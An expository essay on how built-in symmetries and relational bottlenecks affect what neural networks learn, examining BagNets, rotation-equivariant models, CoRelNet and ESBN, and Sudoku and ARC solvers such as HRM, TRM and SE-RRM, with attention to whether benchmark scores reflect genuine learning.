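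A BagNet using 17×17-pixel patches from 224×224 images had the right category among its top five answers 80.5% of the time, and 87.6% with 33×33 patches. Training did shape the patch detectors here, but the architecture prevented the network from learning how the parts of an object fit together. It could still score this well because small details often reveal the category. For example, BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers like to hold up their catch for photographs. Brendel and Bethge note that an image with five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

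A high ImageNet score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the overall shape of objects. Brendel and Bethge suggest that the leading networks of the time also relied mainly on many weak local clues. When they scrambled images in a way that roughly preserved local features, the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder. But they also found that distant parts of an image interacted more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks.

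### What later tests show about arrangement

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images into squares and shuffled them. A conventionally trained ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network, kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3×3 grid and 28% with a 6×6 grid. The same architecture with a modern training procedure kept 62% on the 6×6 grid, and human participants kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the conventionally trained network relied mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance.

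The drop on the finer grid doesn't rule out a strategy based on small patches, because a BagNet would also lose much of its evidence on that grid. The squares there are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33×33 windows in the original image survive the shuffle intact, compared with more than 40% on the coarser grid. The images may also have favoured the older network, since the researchers chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

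Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test that penalizes models for ignoring how the parts of an image are arranged. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing succeeds about once in 81 tries. A model exactly invariant to patch order would never succeed, because it would give both pictures the same answer.

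BagNet's patches can straddle the seams between squares, so its output isn't exactly the same for both pictures, but it still scored close to chance. Two vision transformers of the same size had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% for one trained on labelled images and 75.0% for one trained to match images with text. On the anagrams, the first scored 23.6% and the second 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracy didn't reflect this large difference in how well they used the arrangement of parts.

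Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in a middle layer of a transformer with a high anagram score. The score fell sharply when patches could exchange information only with near neighbours, but barely changed when they could do so only with distant ones. In this network, the anagram score depends on combining information from distant parts of the image.

### Which way up the data is

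To measure how strongly a dataset favours standard orientations, Lawrence and colleagues randomly rotate every item in half of it and train a small network to tell the rotated half from the untouched half. If the dataset has no preferred orientation, the network can't do better than 50% accuracy on held-out items. If every object has one recognisable standard orientation and the random rotations can be by any angle, accuracy can approach 100%.

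For quarter turns the maximum is 87.5%, because a random choice among four rotations leaves a quarter of the "rotated" items upright. These are an eighth of all items, and the network can't identify them as rotated. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network reached 86.9%. With 3D rotations, it reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on QM9, a set of about 133,000 small molecules.

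QM9's preferred orientations probably come from the software that generated the 3D structures, which can align molecules by default. A network can learn this alignment even if chemists have no reason to care about it.

Testing only on upright examples can't reveal whether a model copes with rotation. A network trained on upright MNIST digits scored 98.8% on upright test digits, but 40.7% when Lawrence and colleagues rotated each test digit by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. About a quarter of those digits stayed upright, so its accuracy on the rest was about 21%. On ModelNet40, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 16.9% when the shapes were rotated. An exactly rotation-invariant network would, by construction, score the same on the upright and rotated versions of a test set.

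On upright ModelNet40 shapes, however, the network with built-in rotation symmetry scored about 60%, 18 points below the ordinary network. Architecture doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the ordinary network also fell to 62% on upright shapes when it was trained on randomly rotated ones. Orientation helps to identify some objects, and both methods discard it. Lawrence and colleagues found that a network could predict an object's category from an estimate of its orientation alone with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotations had removed the connection between orientation and category.

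Orientation helps to tell a handwritten 6 from a 9. If one person's 9 looks exactly like another person's 6 rotated by 180 degrees, a network invariant to half turns must get one of them wrong. In practice, most people write the two digits differently enough that such a network can use other details to distinguish them. The network with built-in symmetry under quarter turns scored 98.0% on upright digits, only 0.8 points less than the ordinary network.

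On QM9, by contrast, a symmetric network roughly halved the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its electric charge is distributed. The test molecules had the standard alignment, but orientation was almost useless for predicting this property, so the network lost little by ignoring it.

The benefit may come from locality. When Lawrence and colleagues repeated their classifier test on small neighbourhoods of atoms from QM9, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. In ModelNet40, it fell from about 97% for whole shapes to 56% for groups of ten neighbouring points. So the same small part occurs at many angles even where whole objects don't. A symmetric network that processes its input locally can reuse what it has learned about a group of atoms wherever that group occurs and whichever way it faces. Lawrence and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since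 the measurements don't establish that such reuse causes the improvement.

### From a quarter of the circle to all of it

Built-in rotation symmetry is most useful when training covers only some orientations and the task is the same in all of them. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested this with networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Wang trained them on scenes covering a 90-degree range of orientations, then rotated a held-out test set to angles outside that range and compared the errors with those inside it.

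An error of 1 means the network does no better than predicting that nothing will change. The errors below for the simulated block and the 3D shapes come from single runs, and the ratios are medians over five runs. The robot data is recordings from a real arm that mostly pointed downwards, so its training orientations were the ones that occurred naturally.

| Task | Equivariant network's error | Ratio at new angles | Ordinary network's error | Ratio at new angles |
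|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a simulated block | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 12.7 |
| Moving 3D shapes | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Moving a real robot arm | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 11.4 |

The ratio of 1.00 follows from the design. Rotating the scene rotates both the prediction and the correct answer by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. This is true for any weights, so an untrained equivariant network would also have a ratio of 1.00, as would a rule that always predicts no change. Wang therefore calls the measured ratio an "implementation check" and says that the many results of 1.00 in the paper don't count as independent evidence.

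Training determined the size of the error within the original range, and the symmetry extended that level of performance to every other angle. The error was very small for the robot arm and moderate for the simulated block and the 3D shapes. Elsewhere, the paper gives a 3D error of about 0.43. The rotated test scenes are new test items because they are copies of held-out scenes, not training scenes. However, accuracy on them provides no more evidence of learning than accuracy on the unrotated held-out scenes already did.

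Some of the results do not fully match the paper's summary. Wang writes that the ordinary network fits the training range, but on the simulated block its error in that range was 1.14, worse than predicting no change. In another test with synthetic data, the equivariant network's ratio was 1.17, although the paper describes every result as flat and its theorem allows only rounding errors. The ordinary network in the comparison was also never trained on rotated examples. When Wang added them to its training data, its ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, which removed most of the equivariant network's practical advantage.

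In the block-pushing task, the ordinary network's error for the pusher's position stayed below 0.1 at all angles, but its error for the direction the block faced rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The equivariant network's error for the block's direction stayed at 0.56, so its predictions were consistent but not especially accurate.

The guarantee also depends on the rest of the system. Wang used the predictions to plan how to turn the block to a target angle, in 48 tasks that each appeared in both familiar and unfamiliar orientations. With a planner that had the same rotation symmetry, the equivariant network's final error was the same in both, while the ordinary network's was 3.7 degrees larger on average in unfamiliar orientations. Wang then broke the planner's symmetry by confining actions to a square instead of a disk and using a search that was not symmetric. The equivariant network's results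 on individual tasks then differed between orientations by as much as 34 degrees, although the average difference remained close to zero.

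## Same or different: comparing objects without recognising them

Rotating a picture leaves its objects recognisable, but some tests replace every object with one the network has never encountered, so only the relations between objects carry over from training. In the network designs that do best with very few training shapes, a fixed calculation detects sameness before any training. Researchers nevertheless usually take a high score as a sign that the network has learned an abstract relation such as sameness.

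### Rules for unfamiliar shapes

The tests go back to a 1999 study by the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, in which seven-month-old infants heard sequences like "ga ni ga" and "li na li". The infants picked up the pattern, ABA, and generalized it to new syllables, whereas neural networks tended to overfit to the particular syllables. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built four tasks of this kind from pictures of 100 Unicode characters, which serve as the shapes:

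- Same/different: decide whether two pictures show the same shape.
- Relational match-to-sample: given a pair of shapes that are either the same or different, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation.
- Distribution of three: one row contains three shapes and a second row contains two of them. Choose the missing one from four options.
- Identity rules: one row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA. Choose the shape that completes a second row in the same pattern.

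In the hardest version, a network trains on only five shapes (two for the same/different task) and is tested only on the rest. Webb and colleagues' network, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), scored 95% or more on all four tasks. They concluded that human-like abstraction requires variable binding, the ability to treat A and B as placeholders that any shape can fill.

### CoRelNet's table of similarities

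Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, reduced this design to a simpler network, CoRelNet. It processes a problem in five steps:

1. An encoder, which is a small convolutional network, turns each picture separately into a code of 128 numbers.
2. A normalisation step rescales each of the 128 numbers across the pictures in the problem, so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
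3. The network takes the dot product of every pair of codes, including each code with itself, and arranges the results in a square table.
4. A function called softmax turns each row of the table into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values.
5. A small decoder receives this table, and nothing else, and outputs the answer.

Suppose the codes had only two numbers, (3, 1) for a star and (1, 5) for a moon. In the ABA sequence star, moon, star, the first numbers are 3, 1, 3, and normalisation turns them into 0.71, −1.41, 0.71. The second numbers, 1, 5, 1, become −0.71, 1.41, −0.71. The dot product is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for star with star, −1 − 1 = −2 for star with moon, and 2 + 2 = 4 for moon with moon. Softmax turns these values into the ABA column below. The other columns show the results for star, moon, moon and for three stars.

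| Row of the table | ABA | ABB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Second picture | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Third picture | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

If an anchor, coded (8, 2), replaces the star and a leaf, coded (2, 7), replaces the moon, the first numbers become 8, 2, 8. Normalisation again turns these into 0.71, −1.41, 0.71. The second numbers also come out as before, so the decoder receives the same table. This happens for any two shapes whose codes differ in both numbers.

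In the real network, the tables for different shapes are only nearly the same. A full identity-rules problem contains nine pictures of several shapes, and the normalisation also has an adjustable scale and offset.

### What is left for the decoder to learn

The decoder therefore gets a familiar input even when the shape is unfamiliar. Consistently replacing each shape with another leaves the correct answers in these tasks unchanged, and CoRelNet has this symmetry built in, at least approximately. With 100 shapes, same/different has 10,000 ordered pairs but only two orbits, which are the 100 pairs of identical shapes and the 9,900 pairs of different ones. Once the training set contains one pair of each kind, every test pair is a covered test item, and a symmetric lookup with two stored answers scores 100%.

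Kerg and colleagues also ran tests that withheld patterns as well as shapes. In one, CoRelNet had to match triplets of shapes. The training triplets had the patterns AAA, ABA and BAA, and the test triplets had only ABC and AAB. Replacing shapes cannot turn a training pattern into a test pattern, so a symmetric lookup could only have guessed. CoRelNet's accuracy was almost perfect. It did equally well on a version of identity rules with rows of four, where training rows had at most two different shapes and test rows had exactly three.

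The decoder must have learned something more general than a list of patterns, perhaps how to compare one part of the table with another. These results are much better evidence of learning than the scores on the four basic tasks. But the ability had limits, since CoRelNet's accuracy dropped when the training rows of four also excluded both ABAA and ABAB, although excluding only one of them did not lower it.

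### Changing one part at a time

Kerg and colleagues then froze the encoder at its random starting weights, as researchers have done with image classifiers. On the four basic tasks, CoRelNet and two related networks did about as well on average as with trained encoders. Webb and colleagues had reported the same for ESBN and also tried a transformer with a random encoder. The table gives their results for the fewest training shapes.

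| Task | Training shapes | Chance | ESBN, trained encoder | ESBN, random encoder | Transformer, trained encoder | Transformer, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 72.3% | 50.6% |
| Relational match-to-sample | 5 | 50% | 95.0% | 93.8% | 79.8% | 46.8% |
| Distribution of three | 5 | 25% | 99.7% | 100% | 32.1% | 26.9% |
| Identity rules | 5 | 25% | 99.2% | 100% | 67.1% | 27.5% |

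ESBN's random encoder was a single layer that mixed the 1,024 pixels of a picture into 128 numbers. It worked because two pictures of the same character are identical pixel by pixel, and any fixed calculation gives identical pictures the same code. A random calculation also almost always gives different pictures different codes, so the network can compare shapes without having learned anything about how they look. The transformer passes the codes themselves to its later layers, and with a random encoder its accuracy fell to about chance on all four tasks.

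Another experiment replaced the dot product zᵢ·zⱼ with (W₁zᵢ)·(W₂zⱼ), where W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of weights, and accuracy on unfamiliar shapes fell. Training could have recovered the original comparison by making the two tables suitably alike, but it didn't. Kerg and colleagues explain that the symmetric dot product always gives identical objects a higher score than different ones. This is true for codes of equal length, but not in general. For example, the dot product of (1, 0) with itself is 1, but with (3, 0) it is 3. In the star-and-moon example, normalisation makes the score for two different shapes negative.

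Accuracy also fell when the decoder received the codes along with the table, because it could then fit details of the training shapes. The drop was smallest on the distribution-of-three task.

The normalisation step deserves more of the credit than it usually gets, because with only two pictures it almost solves same/different alone. If the pictures are identical, every number equals its average and becomes 0. Otherwise, each number that differs becomes 1 for one picture and −1 for the other. Without this step, ESBN never rose above chance on same/different. After training on five shapes, the transformer scored 100% on this task with normalisation and 74% without it.

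### Background colours and a task with two relations

Kerg and colleagues made sameness harder to detect by giving each shape a background colour irrelevant to the answer. A star on red and a star on blue are the same shape but different pictures, so comparing whole pictures gives the wrong answer. Networks with random encoders did poorly on this test. A trained encoder had to learn to ignore colour even around unfamiliar shapes, and it often needed a strong penalty on the size of its codes to do well.

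CoRelNet performed much better when the shapes and colours came as separate pictures. Its same/different accuracy stayed close to perfect with 98 of the 100 shapes withheld, while ESBN and a transformer got worse as more shapes were withheld. In this version, the colours always occupy the same rows and columns of the table, so the decoder can learn to ignore those entries.

CoRelNet did badly on a task that requires a network to classify two objects as matching in colour, shape, both or neither. On unfamiliar shapes it scored 47.2%, compared with 89.1% for a transformer. This score suggests that CoRelNet could only distinguish identical objects from non-identical ones. If the four answers are equally common, a network with that limitation would get the identical quarter right, plus a third of the rest by guessing, for a total of 50%. That is close to CoRelNet's score and to the 49.6% for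 a variant with a transformer as its decoder. Five other designs that don't restrict the decoder to similarity scores reached between 75% and 88%.

The ranking reversed on another task from the same collection, in which the network had to decide whether two rows of shapes followed the same pattern. CoRelNet scored 97.7% and the transformer 50.3%, which is chance. The ranking depended on how well the built-in comparison suited the task. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) similarly warns that this approach may struggle with more complex relations.

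### Abstraction or the designer's choice?

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* that networks should achieve abstraction in this way. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes only the relations between objects to the part of the system that does the reasoning. If the right answer depends only on relations, the bottleneck discards nothing the system needs and leaves far fewer possible solutions to search.

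The motivation for building in the comparison is partly psychological. Young children typically learn a relational task from fewer than 20 examples, while standard networks need thousands. ESBN can learn one from as few as four, which is also the number of ordered pairs that two shapes can form. On this view, the built-in comparison is a hypothesis about how minds learn so quickly, and it would be odd to criticise the network for it.

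A bottleneck can also affect what the encoder learns. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained networks to judge how similar two grey shapes were when the shapes varied in size and brightness. A network that compared the two codes directly learned to represent size and brightness along separate directions. An ordinary network with the same training signal did not, and it was slower to generalize to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. A random encoder could not have produced this result, so training contributed to it.

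In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) trained ten copies of ESBN to compare two shapes, each centred in its own picture. The networks learned the task quickly and generalized perfectly to 13 other styles of drawing, but training left the encoder unchanged. When the same shapes could appear anywhere in their pictures, ESBN didn't learn the task at all.

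Puebla and Bowers then gave the trained networks pairs of random-noise pictures. For identical pictures, the predicted probability of "same" was almost 1. Inverting a single pixel in one picture reduced that probability to almost 0. If these copies of ESBN included normalisation, it probably explains this sensitivity, since it turns even a tiny difference between two codes into 1 and −1. Puebla and Bowers call ESBN's success a shortcut, because the network had compared whole pictures and not the objects in them.

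The shapes that ESBN failed on were already in separate pictures, and only their positions varied. Defenders of ESBN have replied that it assumes some other system has already separated the objects in a scene, but that assumption held in this test. A successor that separates the objects itself and then compares them by dot product fared little better on a harder task, relational match-to-sample with new styles of drawing. It averaged 62.5%, while a standard convolutional network averaged 62.6%.

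The sceptics are right that a basic test can't show that training taught the network to recognise sameness if a random encoder scores as well as a trained one. Even *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* (2023), which favours the bottleneck, notes that the part that learns the rule has no access to details of the objects "by design". But the sceptics' point doesn't refute the case for building in the comparison, which rests on how few examples the network then needs. Their point also leaves open how much the decoder learns, and the tests with withheld patterns favour the proponents on that question.

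### Sameness without a bottleneck

Networks without a bottleneck can pass the same tests if they train on more shapes. The transformer that Webb and colleagues tested scored between 92% and 100% on the four tasks when it trained on 15 of the 100 shapes instead of five, though it too had the normalisation step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that ordinary networks can also learn to compare one relation with another if each object's code is spread over many numbers.

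In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) worked out how an ordinary network can learn to detect sameness. Their MLP receives two codes, z₁ and z₂, joined end to end, and has no built-in comparison. When the settings allow its internal features to change substantially during training, some units develop opposite weights for the two codes. Such a unit computes v·z₁ − v·z₂, which is zero for any two identical objects, even ones that weren't in the training data. The network thus learns from examples a comparison much like the one built into CoRelNet.

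Their approximate formula predicts 97.5% accuracy on unfamiliar objects after training on five objects, regardless of code length, and simulations agreed closely. When the settings kept the features almost fixed, the network needed many more training objects, in the worst case in proportion to the square of the code's length. The better settings also worked on images with two blocks of random pixels in varying places. This resembles the variation that ESBN failed to handle, although these blocks could appear only at fixed positions on a grid.

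A built-in comparison doesn't guarantee that training finds the intended rule, either. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), Tong and Pehlevan gave networks five points on a circle and a sixth point, and asked them to pick whichever of the five was closest to the sixth. The correct answer is the point with the largest dot product with the sixth. A network with a bottleneck received exactly those five dot products, and it learned the task with the least computation. But when the training problems always listed the points in clockwise order, it did poorly on points in random order, so it had learned something that depended on the order. On another task, finding the one point that lay off a line, the same kind of network failed until it had two extra layers, while an MLP without a bottleneck succeeded.

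Large language models can follow ABA and ABB rules too. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the openly available model Llama3-70B two examples of a rule in arbitrary words or word fragments, and it completed a third correctly 95% of the time. They traced this ability to three groups of attention components. The first marks each item as an A or a B according to which earlier item it matches, the second predicts whether an A or a B comes next, and the third retrieves the item with that role. The first group's output reflects the pattern of matches rather than the items themselves, much as in a relational bottleneck, but the model developed this separation in training instead of having it built in.

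Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB sequences of arbitrary symbols, then replaced the internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other. If a network represents the rule separately from the symbols, its answer should switch to fit the other rule. With 10,000 symbols, the answer switched every time in a standard transformer and in an MLP with no attention. It switched about 90% of the time in a transformer that used a learned comparison instead of the dot product. The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

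With only 100 symbols and two rules, the transformer reached 95% accuracy on unseen sequences, but its answer switched just 5% of the time. It evidently relied on statistics of individual symbols, and it developed the more abstract mechanism only after much longer training. So even a model without a built-in comparison can reach high accuracy before it learns the intended mechanism.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. But their networks trained on millions of sequences, and every symbol in the test had also appeared in training. CoRelNet and ESBN trained on a handful of shapes and were tested only on unfamiliar ones, where a built-in comparison helps most.

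## Renaming symbols: Sudoku and ARC puzzles

Two stored answers were enough for the same/different task because swapping shapes left only two orbits. Sudoku and ARC puzzles also use interchangeable symbols (digits and colours), but they have far too many orbits for stored answers to be much use. Symmetry can still raise a solver's score by reducing the data the solver needs, and it can let a network accept symbols absent from training.

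### The symmetries of a Sudoku

A Sudoku is a 9×9 grid with some digits filled in. The solver must fill the remaining cells so that each row, column and 3×3 block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The digits are only labels, so swapping the 3s and 7s produces another valid puzzle, and the same swap turns the old solution into the new one. The correct solution is therefore equivariant to renaming, and there are 9! = 362,880 ways to rename the nine digits.

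Certain rearrangements of the grid also preserve the rules. The rows form three bands of three, each one block high. There are 6 ways to order the bands and 6 ways to order the rows within each band, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements of the rows. The columns can be arranged in the same number of ways, and reflecting the grid across its diagonal doubles the total, giving 2 × 1,296² = 3,359,232 rearrangements, including rotations. Exchanging two rows from different bands isn't included, because it can put the same digit twice in one block.

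Renaming and rearranging together give a typical puzzle about 1.2 trillion versions. The approximately 6.67 × 10²¹ completed grids therefore fall into roughly 5.5 billion orbits. There are even more essentially different puzzles, because each completed grid yields many puzzles, depending on which cells stay visible.

### Solvers that train on transformed copies

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small recurrent solver (HRM). A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to an internal state, so it can take many steps without having many layers. HRM has 27 million weights in two parts, one of which updates more often than the other. After each round of updates, it outputs a filled grid. Training corrects the output of every round, and the next round continues from the state the last one left. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced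 the two parts with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 million weights in its best Sudoku version.

Both papers use Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. TRM solved 87.4%, and a version of TRM that uses attention solved 74.7%.

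Neither network has the renaming symmetry built in, because each digit has its own learned list of numbers. Both train on transformed copies of puzzles instead. HRM's training permutes digits and bands, and TRM's uses 1,000 shuffled copies of each training puzzle. A thousand copies is less than a billionth of a typical orbit, so the networks have to generalize from a very small sample of it.

Transformed copies of training puzzles can't explain the test scores. Wang and colleagues state that their split is orbit-disjoint, meaning that no test puzzle is an equivalent version of a training puzzle. A random split would have been nearly as good. If the solutions were random grids, the expected number of test puzzles, out of 423,000, that share a solution with one of the 1,000 training puzzles would be only about 0.08, even counting all renamings and rearrangements. A copy would also need matching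 visible cells. Real collections are less varied than random grids and can include several versions of one hard puzzle, so the explicit check is still worthwhile.

A symmetric lookup would therefore score practically 0% on this test, since it would have almost no chance of guessing more than 50 empty cells correctly. Almost everything HRM and TRM get right must come from something they learned that works on new puzzles.

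### Building the renaming in

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) introduces SE-RRM, a network that makes the renaming symmetry exact. HRM and TRM keep one list of numbers for each cell, while SE-RRM keeps one for every combination of a cell and a symbol. If a cell contains a 3, its entry for 3 holds a learned list, and its entries for the other digits hold zeros. If the cell contains a 7, the same list goes into its entry for 7. Only special symbols, such as the one for an empty cell, have their own lists.

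Each layer then applies attention twice, first across the cells for each symbol separately and then across the symbols for each cell separately. Finally, the network scores every entry and fills each cell with the highest-scoring symbol. All these steps treat the digits alike, so renaming the digits in the puzzle only renames them in the answer, whatever the weights are. The network has no built-in symmetry for rearranging rows and columns. It needs position information to identify which cells share a row or a block, and it still trains on 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle.

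SE-RRM solved 93.7% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles with only 2 million weights. In the same study, HRM solved 63.5% and TRM with attention solved 71.9%. The study's further experiments don't support crediting the whole difference to symmetry. All the networks in the table below ended training on a puzzle after a random number of rounds, whereas TRM normally uses a learned stopping rule.

| Network | Training settings | Position code | Puzzles solved |
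|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | TRM's | One-dimensional | 79.4% |
| SE-RRM | TRM's | One-dimensional | 68.4% |
| SE-RRM | SE-RRM's | One-dimensional | 95.4% |
| SE-RRM | SE-RRM's | Two-dimensional | 93.7% |
| SE-RRM with a separate list for each digit | SE-RRM's | Two-dimensional | 89.7% |

With TRM's settings, the symmetric network, SE-RRM, scored lower than TRM. Changing only the settings raised its score by 27 points, although its symmetry was exact both times. TRM solved no puzzles with SE-RRM's settings and two-dimensional position code. It also solved none using that position code with its own settings and random stopping, so training seems to have failed.

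The most direct estimate of the gain from exact symmetry is 4 points, the difference between the last two rows. This may understate the benefit of the whole idea. The network with separate lists still has an entry for every symbol and attention across them, so it can learn to treat the digits nearly alike.

Both models solved more puzzles when run for more rounds at test time. This is separate evidence of a learned procedure, because a table of stored answers would gain nothing from more rounds. SE-RRM solved 16% of the puzzles after one round, 93.7% after the usual 16 and 98.8% after 128. TRM solved 2.5%, 71.9% and 79.8% after the same numbers of rounds.

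Freinschlag and colleagues also tried SE-RRM on mazes, where the symbols stand for different things, such as walls and the start and end points. The network solved none of the 1,000 test mazes with the renaming symmetry enforced, but solved 88.8% when each symbol had a separate list.

### From 9×9 grids to other sizes

Freinschlag and colleagues then took networks trained only on 9×9 Sudokus and tested them on other sizes. The rules are the same, but a 4×4 Sudoku has four digits and 2×2 blocks, and a 16×16 one has sixteen symbols and 4×4 blocks.

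| Grid | Test puzzles | Solved by SE-RRM | Empty cells SE-RRM got right | Solved by HRM and TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 288 | 95.5% | 99.2% | 0% |
| 16×16 | 216 | 0% | 52.0% | Cannot run |
| 25×25 | 42 | 0% | 31.5% | Cannot run |

SE-RRM can run on the larger grids only because of its built-in symmetry. HRM and TRM have no list of numbers for a tenth symbol, while SE-RRM uses the same list for every symbol and can add as many symbols as it needs. An untrained SE-RRM could accept a 25×25 puzzle but could not solve it, because the renaming symmetry doesn't include the rule that each symbol appears once in every row, column and block. The network has to learn that rule from 9×9 examples, in a form that also works for longer rows and bigger blocks.

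The network filled 52% of the cells correctly on 16×16 grids, where random choice would get about 6%, so some of what it learned did transfer. But choosing at random among the symbols not yet present in a cell's row, column and block would also beat 6%, and the network solved none of the large puzzles.

The 4×4 result is much stronger evidence of learning, since no 4×4 puzzle was in the training set. But the number of independent tests may be smaller than it looks. There are 288 completed 4×4 grids, and the test set apparently has one puzzle for each. Four digits can be renamed in 24 ways, so the grids form only 12 orbits, or groups of grids that differ only by renaming. If two puzzles from the same orbit also have clues in the same positions, SE-RRM must get both right or both wrong.

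HRM and TRM could have learned the rules for 9×9 Sudoku and still scored 0% on 4×4 grids, so Freinschlag and colleagues go too far in concluding from these scores that the networks "did not learn the intrinsic Sudoku rules". Both networks had been trained on the digits 1 to 4, but the smaller grid changed how positions relate to each other. They process the grid as one long row of cells, in which the cell directly below another is nine places further on in a 9×9 grid but four places further on in a 4×4 grid. SE-RRM's two-dimensional position code avoids this problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the renaming symmetry.

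In *G-RRM*, Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) continued training a 9×9 SE-RRM on 100 puzzles of each larger size. It then solved 22.0% of 100 new 16×16 puzzles and 51.1% of 90 new 25×25 puzzles. The larger size was probably easier because only half the cells in the 25×25 puzzles were empty, compared with 63% in the 16×16 ones. These scores can't be compared exactly with the earlier zeros because the test puzzles were different, but they suggest that the model had failed because it lacked knowledge of the larger grids, and that a few examples were enough to supply it.

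### Voting over relabelled copies

Training on transformed copies did not fully teach HRM the renaming symmetry. If it had, HRM would solve either every renamed version of a puzzle or none of them, but *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that it solves some versions and not others. Ren and Liu made nine copies of each test puzzle with the digits renamed, ran HRM on them, translated the answers back and took a majority vote, excluding runs that had not stopped by themselves within the permitted number of rounds. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%.

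HRM is deterministic, so any disagreement among the copies must come from the renaming. If the network were exactly equivariant, all nine copies would lead to the same answer and the vote would change nothing.

Voting helps when right answers agree and wrong answers don't. Suppose a solver has a 40% chance of getting each version of a puzzle right, independently of the others, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The right answer then wins a vote among nine versions if at least two are correct, which happens 93% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, the right answer wins 23% of the time. Voting can lower the score if the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer.

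The score after voting therefore measures the network and the vote together, and can be much higher than the network's accuracy on a single version of the puzzle. The gain also isn't always due to missing symmetry. When Ren and Liu had ten HRM checkpoints, saved at different points in training, vote on the original puzzle, accuracy rose to 64.2%. Combining both kinds of voting gave 85.4%, and adding easier puzzles to the training data raised it to 96.9%.

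They had added the easier puzzles because HRM sometimes failed on a grid with only one empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it reached the right answer and kept it only about 75% of the time, and in other cases it changed a correct grid into a wrong one. Training on partly solved copies removed this failure. HRM had evidently learned something that worked on new hard puzzles but not a general procedure for applying the rules, which would have easily solved the easier ones too.

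Ren and Liu call HRM's behaviour guessing, because its error on a puzzle typically stays level for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. Wang and colleagues thought the intermediate grids looked more like a search that backs up when it reaches a dead end. A sudden drop fits both descriptions, since a search also makes no visible progress until it finds the right branch.

Other kinds of model are inconsistent too. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, tested language models that can fill in the blanks of a text in any order. They gave the models partly solved Sudokus in all eight rotated and reflected versions. On the hardest set, with 32 cells to fill, Dream-7B averaged 68.0% correct. It solved 98.9% of the puzzles in at least one version but only 17.4% in all eight. The 98.9% is an upper limit for any method that picks one of the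 eight answers, and a vote would normally score lower.

### ARC puzzles and their transformed copies

An ARC puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input, usually with two attempts. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, is the original benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is harder.

Most ARC puzzles still make sense after a change of colours or a quarter turn, but only if every grid in the puzzle changes in the same way. In one puzzle, objects move one cell to the right. If all its grids are rotated a quarter turn clockwise, the objects move down instead, and the rotated examples show this. Rotating only the test input would give the wrong answer. With ten colours and eight rotations and reflections, a puzzle has up to about 29 million versions.

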